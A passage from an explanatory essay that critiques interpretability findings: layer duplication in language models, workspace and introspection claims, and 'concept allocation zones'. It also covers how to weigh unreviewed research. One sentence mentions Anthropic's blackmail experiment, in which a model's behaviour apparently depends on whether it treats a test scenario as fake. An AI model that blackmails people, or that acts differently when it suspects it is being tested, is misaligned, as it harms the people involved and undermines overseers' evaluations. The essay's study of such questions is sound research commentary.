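Ng published two more posts in March 2026, reporting that the method also worked in other models and offering an explanation. In the second, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, Ng argued that a model can repeat its middle layers because they represent meaning in a form that doesn't depend on language.

The experiment used eight sentences on topics such as photosynthesis, soup and contract law, each in eight languages. Ng ran all 64 through four models and measured the cosine similarity of every pair at every layer. The post gives these overall averages for Qwen3.5-27B:

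| Pair of sentences | Number of pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different languages | 224 | 0.902 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 |
| Different language and content | 1,568 | 0.829 |

Ng concluded that the model organises its representations by meaning rather than by language, but the first two rows differ by only 0.011. In these figures, language affects similarity nearly as much as content does. Compared with the unrelated pairs in the last row, sharing content raises similarity by 0.073 and sharing a language raises it by 0.062.

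The figures probably understate the difference, because they almost certainly come from the uncentred streams, which have a large part in common that makes every pair look alike. Ng describes them as "after centering", which means subtracting the average vector of all 64 sentences at each layer. But centred vectors add up to zero, so the average similarity over all pairs should be close to zero, and here it is 0.84. If the figures also average over all the layers, they mix the middle layers with the ends, where language should dominate.

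Ng's centred curves are better evidence. From about layer 10 to layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B, pairs with the same content were more similar than pairs in the same language, and the other three models had the same general pattern. Ng used 64 sentences and calls this a proof of concept, but the result is believable because Wu and colleagues had already found a shared format in the middle layers with thousands of translated sentences.

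A second experiment compared English descriptions, Python code and mathematical notation for 12 formulas, such as the one for kinetic energy. In the early layers, similarity depended mainly on format. The same formula in two formats became slightly more similar than two different formulas in the same format only between about layers 27 and 33, in the middle of the network.

A shared format would help explain why a middle layer can handle the output of a later one. But the exact start and end of a useful block, at layers 45 and 51, would be harder to explain, because if all the middle layers use the same format, a model should be able to go back from many points in the middle to many others. Ng revised the post in April and retitled it "Why RYS Works — The Language-Agnostic Middle", but a measure of similarity can't show what the repeated layers compute.

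### Full repetition and damped repetition

Later researchers tested repetition on more models and usually found that simply running a block again did harm. Chen and colleagues suggest a reason. If a block adds some update to the stream, running it twice adds roughly twice as much, and the later layers haven't learned to handle the result. They therefore divide the update into K smaller steps. With x for the stream and g(x) for the block's ordinary output, each step is

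new x = x + (1/K) × (g(x) − x)

Suppose the block always adds 10 to a number. Running it twice adds 20, while running two half-steps adds 5 each time, for the usual total of 10. In a real model, the second half-step starts from a slightly different stream than the first, so its update differs and the final output changes a little. Chen and colleagues also blend this output with that of a single ordinary pass. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) similarly mixes old and new states to keep repeated blocks stable.

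This damped repetition is closer to running the block once in smaller steps than to running it twice, so a gain from it only weakly supports Ng's idea that the model benefits from thinking about the problem again.

The gains were modest. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by less than that, and 6 got worse. The largest gain was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro. Chen and colleagues describe their method as one fixed recipe for the middle four layers, but they also say the main results show the best configuration for each model family. One gain came from layers 4 to 7 of a small Llama model, a position they call very early. Some of the selection effect may therefore remain.

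They avoided it in a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct by fixing the choice of layers before scoring anything. Accuracy rose on all eight benchmarks, by half a point on average. With undamped repetition, by contrast, a model's average over 16 tasks fell from about 56% to 38% as the number of passes grew to six.

Chen and colleagues also varied the block size in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers. They used two half-steps each time and measured the changes in points on the same 16 tasks.

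| Layers repeated | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 | +0.18 |
| 13–14 | +0.06 |
| 13–15 | +0.21 |
| 12–15 | +0.55 |
| 11–16 | −0.82 |
| 8–19 | −0.63 |
| All 28 | −27.73 |

A block of twelve layers did no worse than a block of six, although it would have cut across more circuits, and even a single layer gave a slight gain. The drop between four layers and six therefore may not mark the edge of a circuit. Apart from the last row, the differences are small enough that their exact order may not mean much.

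### Repeating each layer before the next

Chen and colleagues also made a comparison that bears directly on the recipe account. For a block of three layers, A, B and C, they could repeat the whole block or repeat each layer before moving on:

- whole block: A, B, C, A, B, C
- layer by layer: A, A, B, B, C, C

If the layers are steps that must run as a complete unit, the second order should lose the benefit, because repeating layer by layer never feeds the block's finished result back into layer A. Chen and colleagues report that the two orders gave broadly similar quality in dense models, but layer by layer was usually better in mixture-of-experts models. On one science benchmark, Moonlight-16B gained 0.51 points with layer-by-layer repetition and lost 1.45 when the whole block was repeated.

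This is the best evidence against indivisible blocks, though the comparison used damped steps. In the later studies, repeating blocks at full strength has mostly damaged models, so a defender of Ng's account would need to show that repeating a complete block at full strength does something that damped repetition can't.

### Seven layers in Qwen3-8B

Sukthanker and Cameron came closest to repeating Ng's experiment. They ran seven middle layers of Qwen3-8B, layers 13 to 19 of 36, twice at full strength. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 76.3% to 54.0%. They had chosen those layers for damped repetition, so a search like Ng's might have found a block that lowers accuracy less when repeated at full strength. Ng also expects less from small models, and reports never finding a block in one that helped across tasks when repeated. So the result doesn't refute the gain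 in Qwen2-72B, but it does show that seven middle layers of a good model can't generally be run twice without damage.

With damping, Sukthanker and Cameron could move a seven-layer window through the network, two layers at a time. Their blend was

output = 0.25 × one ordinary pass + 0.75 × two half-steps

Duplicating a window of layers that started in the first seven layers made average accuracy on three benchmarks collapse. Duplicating one that started anywhere from layer 8 to layer 16 raised it, and duplicating deeper ones left it unchanged or lowered it. This is hard to reconcile with discrete units of about seven layers. Moving the window by two layers should cut two steps off one circuit and add two from the next, yet several overlapping windows all raised accuracy.

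The main result for repetition without training was not statistically significant. Accuracy in Qwen3-8B rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K (p = 0.06) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500 (p = 0.74), while each token needed 25% more computation. A version that used more computation significantly improved GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores, but made text generation about 1.7 times slower. In Qwen3-32B, the best version scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher on all six tasks. Most changes in the models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters were not significant.

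A slowdown this large is a serious drawback. The ordinary Qwen3-14B scored 80.2% on MATH-500, compared with 76.6% for the faster repeated version of Qwen3-8B, and takes about 1.3 times as long.

### Training a model to use the repeated layers

The jump back to an earlier layer should do less harm if the model can adapt to it. Sukthanker and Cameron fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on the same data, with and without a repeated block. The scores are averages over GSM8K and MATH-500.

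| Model | Without repetition | With repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model improved, and it improved in all four training runs. This result doesn't support Ng's view that larger models benefit more because their functions are more separate. But it doesn't test that view directly, because Ng's 72-billion-parameter model had no such training.

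Part of the small model's gain came from finishing more often rather than reasoning better. Without a repeated block, it often ran out of space before giving an answer. A rule that forces the model to stop reasoning and answer in time raised the score of the version without repetition from 44% to 54%. When both versions used the rule, repetition still gave an advantage of about 2.5 points, even after allowing for its extra computation. The version with repetition was also right more often on problems that both had finished without the rule.

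Training also made the choice of layers matter less. Sukthanker and Cameron fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with repeated layers and found that, on the main benchmarks, the block from their search no longer clearly outperformed the same block moved elsewhere, or even a random arrangement that used the same compute.

### Where models tolerate repetition

The best layers to repeat aren't always in the middle. In an exhaustive search on the 4- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, repeating eight layers at the very start of the network scored best, and repeating blocks that start at layers 13 to 20 made text prediction worse. The score was a version of perplexity adjusted for confidence, which is only a rough guide to accuracy.

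In the peer-reviewed paper *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Findings of EMNLP, 2025), Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar found benefits near the start as well. They duplicated only the attention part of each layer, and report that doing this once or twice in the first layers often improved performance significantly, with or without fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict Ng's finding that repeating whole early layers does damage, because Eyal and colleagues didn't repeat the MLPs. But if repeating early attention can also help, a gain from repetition alone doesn't show what kind of computation the repeated layers do, or that they form a reasoning circuit.

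There is better evidence that some models still work when large middle blocks are repeated. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes duplicating layers from the 7th to the 29th in a Korean and English model to make a deeper one with 48 layers. Before any further training, the deeper model scored about as well as the original. The developers had picked layers whose outputs were similar to one another. The range is far longer than the seven or so layers that Ng considers the right size for a circuit. Goliath-120b also worked with long overlapping ranges.

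A model can tolerate a repeated block if earlier layers can still read the residual stream and adding the block's updates again does little damage. Claiming that layers 45 to 51 of Qwen2-72B are a circuit therefore requires evidence from the ordinary model, in which each layer runs once. Path patching could show whether layer 46 depends more on what layer 45 writes than on the output of layer 44, and whether the chain stops at layer 51. If layer 52 relies on the block's output as heavily as layer 51 relies on layer 50's, the edge in the heatmap doesn't mark where the computation ends.

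## How to weigh findings that were not peer reviewed

Ng published the layer duplication results on a personal blog, so no reviewer could ask for the leaderboard scores of neighbouring blocks. Much of the other evidence about where behaviours sit in a network was also published without peer review, the process in which a conference or journal asks other researchers to judge a paper before accepting it. Some of that work is careful, and some reviewed work has misled people, so peer review is only a rough guide to how far to trust a localisation claim.

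### Where the field publishes

Reviewed papers mostly appear at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Conference workshops present work at an earlier stage, often on posters, after a lighter check. Most papers circulate first as preprints, which their authors post online, and review can take much of a year. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of the field's unsolved problems by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research that September.

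Companies publish much of their research on their own websites, as anything from short notes to very long studies. Anthropic asks readers to treat the early results in its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and anyone who cites those results should pass on that warning. Company websites can also include checks on other companies' work. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, for example, researchers tried Anthropic's method on a mechanism that was already understood.

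Many independent researchers post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where authors often state an "epistemic status", meaning how sure they are and why. The epistemic status of *Verified knowledge extraction from language models* describes the work as a pilot on one small model. The researchers extracted 55 facts from the model and found all 55 correct. They then tested a constant guess as a baseline, and answering "French" for every subject passed the same test 88.9% of the time. A smaller effect remained, but the high base rate explained most of the headline result. The baseline was far more useful to readers than the epistemic status, because a cautious author can still be wrong.

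Forum authors also publish failures that a conference might not accept, as in *Two failed pre-registered predictions*. Pre-registering a prediction means recording it publicly before running the experiment, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

The newest kind of publication is a study that an AI agent mostly ran. In *J-space, open models*, Elie, who warns readers of being "not an expert in this domain", let Anthropic's model Fable design and run follow-ups to the workspace paper almost autonomously. One experiment measured how long a small change to the residual stream keeps affecting later tokens. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of a change in the middle band of a Qwen model was still 56% as strong after 96 tokens as after 12, which suggested that the band holds information for a long time. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the figure fell to 26%, and the effect kept shrinking. The experiments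 took little effort to run, which made that correction easy but also makes it easy to try a hundred analyses and write up only the best one.

### What two committees agree on

NeurIPS has tested the consistency of its reviewing twice. In 2014 the organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the results for the 166 papers that both committees judged.

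| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, but they still agreed more often than they would have by chance. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 11 acceptances instead of 22, and disagreed on 64 papers instead of 43. Rejections were more repeatable, since committee 2 also rejected 82% of the papers that committee 1 rejected.

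By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold, according to NeurIPS (2021), and the conference ran the experiment again with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. If each committee had accepted about 26% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 38%. As in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had reviewed everything again. These figures are five years old and come from one conference, so they are only a rough guide to reviewing in 2026.

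Two committees can also agree on a paper and both miss the same mistake, and reviewers usually judge the written paper without rerunning its experiments. In the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS eventually rejected four papers for flaws it considered fatal, although one of the two committees had recommended accepting each of them. That count can include only flaws that somebody noticed. However, NeurIPS warns that the disagreement between committees may partly reflect how authors responded to reviews. For 50 papers, they responded only to the reviews of the copy with the higher average score.

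Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed the 2014 papers for seven years. They attribute half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective judgement. The scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that came out elsewhere. If citations are a fair measure of quality, reviewers seem to have been better at ranking weak papers than good ones. Citations may not be a fair measure for localisation claims, because a method can be influential for years before anyone finds out what its results mean.

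Passing peer review does not guarantee that a paper's conclusions will hold, as causal tracing shows. The method passed review at NeurIPS in 2022, but a year later Hase and colleagues showed that its traces were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The traces were real measurements, so review had not simply failed, but it took a new experiment to show that the inference from them needed qualifying.

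Review may also change a paper very little. Between the preprint and the NeurIPS version of Lad and colleagues' study of deleted and swapped layers, the accuracy figures stayed the same and the wording became a little more cautious. A careful reader of the preprint could have made the same adjustment. NeurIPS's *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* suggests that review at least makes authors reconsider their work, as about half said the first reviews had changed their view of their own paper.

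Some of the field's standard tools first appeared in blog posts, without peer review. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post, and Neel Nanda introduced attribution patching in a blog post too. Other researchers tested both methods, found where they fail, and improved them. These examples are a reason to read blog posts, but a weaker reason to believe new ones, because we remember the two methods that lasted and not the others.

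### Invited commentaries on the workspace paper

Anthropic published the workspace paper on its own site and invited three outside groups to comment on it. Their responses appear together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that gave the paper its name. They had several rounds of discussion with Anthropic in late May and early June 2026 and proposed new experiments, some of which Anthropic then ran. One followed from their point that conscious control in people shows up best when it has to work against habit. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and told it either to name the implied country or to name a different one. They then removed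 the J-lens direction for "France" in one of two ranges of layers:

- In layers 18 to 22, this made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction.
- In layers 9 to 13, it hardly affected naming, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often.

Both ranges lie inside what the paper calls the workspace, so the term covers layers that do rather different things. A conference reviewer might also have asked for this experiment, but the exchange was friendlier and less independent than a conference review. Anthropic chose the commentators and ran the tests, and Dehaene acknowledges using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to help with a first draft.

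The commentary from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, is mostly about wording. It separates three claims that readers could easily confuse: that some representations are available for report and reasoning, that those representations form a unified stream with shared machinery, and that the stream has the structure workspace theory describes. Eleos finds strong support for the first claim but is not convinced of the second. The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on later output, so it isn't surprising that these directions influence a lot. The scores for the attention heads that copy them are also averages, so each head may carry only some of the contents.

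Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the remaining commentary at Anthropic's request, with access to an advance draft. It also appeared on LessWrong as *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), which people sometimes mistake for a separate review. It went further than most peer reviews do, because Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

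| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Finding blocks of similar layers | Similar blocks but less clean, with a middle that looked like two or three overlapping bands |
| Swapping a concept the model is about to report | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model what to think about | Moderate success |
| Tests with several languages and with typos | Repeated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
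| Facts with an unstated middle step | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Did not repeat |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. That is reasonable for the claim that the J-lens finds meaningful content in the middle layers of a large open model, but generous for the claim about reasoning in steps. Swapping "spider" for "ant" was among the workspace paper's clearest causal tests, and the equivalent swaps in Qwen gave no sign of a separate middle step. Nanda attributes this to easy questions, in which pairs like "France" and "Paris" have related directions, and suspects that the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed because of experimental error or a weaker model. These explanations are plausible but untested.

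Nanda also doubts what the blackmail experiment shows. Removing the directions for words like "fake" may simply stop the model from writing those words, and not writing that the scenario is fake may be enough to change its behaviour.

### What outsiders can't check on a closed model

None of the commentators could run a swap or an ablation on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. They could propose experiments, criticise figures and work on other models. A result becomes more believable in general if it repeats on an open model, but if it doesn't, Anthropic can reply that Claude is different, and nobody outside the company can test that claim.

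An earlier Anthropic study shows how long this can drag on. Jack Lindsey added a concept's vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, and then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the change and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Three outside attempts followed on open models:

- *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials.
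- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got the effect in large open models, but the models could detect that something was odd without reliably saying what.
- *Introspection or entropy?* reproduced the result on 14 models, and traces the change in their yes-or-no answers to how confident each model was before the injection.

These disagreements about open models narrow down what the effect might be, but they can't settle what happens in Claude. A commenter on the failed attempt on Llama noted that the decisive experiment would be on Claude and that only someone at Anthropic could run it.

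### Questions to ask of a localisation claim

A reader can check for most of the problems in earlier sections by asking a few questions, which apply equally to conference papers and blog posts.

- Did the researchers choose the site on one set of data and test it on another?
- Did they compare it with random directions or sites, and with other layers at a similar depth?
- Did they change something inside the model and measure its output, or only read activations?
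- Did they test rival units, such as single heads against whole layers?
- Are the code, the weights and the failed attempts public?
- Has anyone else repeated the result?
- Does the wording go further than the test?

A study doesn't need a perfect answer to every question. A weak answer about controls matters most, because without controls there may be no real effect to explain.

### Henry's concept allocation zones

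*Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026) is a good study to practise on because James Henry, an independent researcher who works as a security consultant, has published so much about its faults. In the post, dated 8 September 2026, Henry reports tests of 17 concepts, such as negation and deception, in 28 open models, and claims to have found where in the network each concept matters most.

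The method comes from two earlier preprints. It works like this:

1. Give the model about 250 pairs of sentences for a concept, one that expresses it and one that doesn't, and record the stream at the last token after every layer.
2. At each layer, calculate how well the stream separates the two groups, as the distance between their averages divided by the typical spread within a group.
3. Plot separation against depth and cut the curve at its low points. Each piece contains one peak, and Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, calls it a zone.
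4. Take the layer just after a zone ends. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, calls this the handoff layer, because the concept's direction changes a lot within a zone and less afterwards.

To test a site, Henry removes the concept's direction from the stream there. With h for the stream and u for the direction from one group's average to the other's, as a vector of length 1,

new h = h − (h · u) × u

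Henry then measures how much separation is left at the last layer. For negation in GPT-2 XL, removing the direction at the peak left 59% of the separation, and removing it at the handoff layer left 31%. Removal at the handoff layer left less separation in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept (68.8%), which came from 26 of the 28 models. Henry concludes that the specific handoff layer matters more than the broader zone.

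Henry doesn't mention any held-out sentences for this comparison, and the same sentence pairs seem to have been used to find the zones and directions and to calculate the final scores. This probably exaggerates the damage at both kinds of site, so it casts more doubt on the percentages than on the comparison between sites. The pairs also had labelling errors, with about 72% of the labels for one concept, exfiltration, reversed until Henry corrected them. Human raters found that many "concept absent" sentences for moral valence, causation and deception expressed the opposite of the concept. Leaving those three concepts out of a slightly larger version of the comparison didn't change the result.

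The post reports that removing the concept's direction did 606.6 times as much damage as removing a random one. That ratio depends mostly on the size of the model, because in a stream with d dimensions, a random direction overlaps any fixed direction by only about 1/d. If removing the concept's direction cuts separation by 60%, the ratio should be about 0.6 × d. The same damage would therefore give a ratio of about 614 in a stream of 1,024 dimensions and 2,458 in one of 4,096. Henry explains this in the preprint and gives a better comparison, which shows that the direction does carry the separation: removing it did more damage than removing any of ten random directions, in every one of 472 combinations.

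The test does not establish whether the handoff layer is special. A handoff layer never comes before the peak, and the test measures separation at the end of the network, so removing the direction later leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild it. In the deepest zone, the handoff layer is always the network's last layer, which is also where Henry measures separation. A fair test needs control layers at about the same depth.

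Henry ran that test. An early version seemed to favour the handoff layers in 94.5% of cases, but it removed the direction at several handoff layers and at only one control layer. With one control for each handoff layer, the test favoured the handoff layers in 263 of 493 combinations (53.3%), which is no better than chance. In a revision dated 12 August, Henry withdrew the claim that the handoff layers are better than other layers at a comparable depth. The post that calls the handoff layer "the address" came out four weeks later and doesn't mention the test.

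The post also compares peaks with layers "just outside" them, where removal did 3.59 times less damage. However, Henry describes these comparison layers as more than three layers from any peak. The comparison is partly circular too, because the peaks were chosen for high separation and the comparison layers have low separation.

Henry changes the stream, which is better than only training a probe, but then measures other activations rather than the model's behaviour. In the post, Henry promises to check "whether the model's behavior actually changes", but according to the August preprint, Henry has designed the behavioural experiment and not run it. These results therefore don't show whether a model with its "negation" direction removed gets negated sentences wrong, and it might not. After Henry removed the direction in Gemma 2 2B, a probe could read the concepts as well as before (0.95,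 compared with 0.948), whereas in GPT-2 the same score fell from 0.995 to 0.64.

The study compares depths but doesn't examine which heads, MLPs or neurons are responsible. Its main unit, the zone, is also hard to test because zones cover the whole network by definition. For the concept of causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone spans all 48 layers. The post presents "across zones, not layers" as a finding about how concepts assemble, but the method couldn't have produced any other answer. The share of concepts with more than one zone, 76.3%, is a real measurement, though it depends on how large a bump in the curve must be to count as a peak.

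The study is more open than most reviewed papers. The models are open, and the code and data are public. Henry pre-registered seven predictions and says that none was simply confirmed. In May, *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)* reported a much stronger handoff effect in models with standard attention (78.3% of trials) than in models with grouped-query attention (47.1%). In the September post, Henry says plainly that this gap disappeared in the larger study.

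Nobody else has repeated the comparison. Henry points out that the August preprint's main figure, 341 of 493 combinations, comes from the same stored run as the 304 of 442, so it is not a second confirmation.

The evidence supports only the claim that, in most of these models, the difference between two groups of sentences lies largely along one direction at a given layer, and that removing that direction late in the network reduces the difference at the end. The blog post goes too far when it calls the zones "causally load-bearing" and says that Gemma stores its concepts in an unusual place. Henry's preprint on the zones correctly states that a zone doesn't show where the causal work happens, and the August revision correctly traces the odd Gemma results to having too few sentence pairs.

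### How large a discount

One reason to discount unreviewed work is the incentives behind it. A blogger wants readers, a company has products and a reputation to protect, and neither has to answer a critic before publishing. Corrections also spread poorly. Henry's correction was public, detailed and easy to find, yet Henry's next post did not reflect it. AI agents will make the problem worse because they can produce a professional-looking study faster than anyone can check it, and readers can no longer take polish as a sign of effort.

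However, peer review is a weak filter for the faults that matter most here. Reviewers can't easily tell from a paper that a control removed the direction at too few layers, and in 2014 a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A reader who ignored everything unreviewed in 2026 would have missed the workspace paper, most of the work on neurons, and the criticism of both, including Henry's depth control.

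Repeating a study has also become easier. Nanda found that a coding agent could reproduce the J-lens fairly well from the paper alone, and fitting a rough version to an open model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight chips. Where the weights and code are public, a researcher will usually learn more from spending a day running the missing control than from the name of a journal.

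Peer review deserves some credit, about as much as one would give a few competent strangers who read the paper and found no obvious mistake. For work on open models, good controls and an independent replication should count for much more. Claims about closed models should be discounted most, whether or not the paper passed review, because reviewers have no more access to the weights than other readers do.
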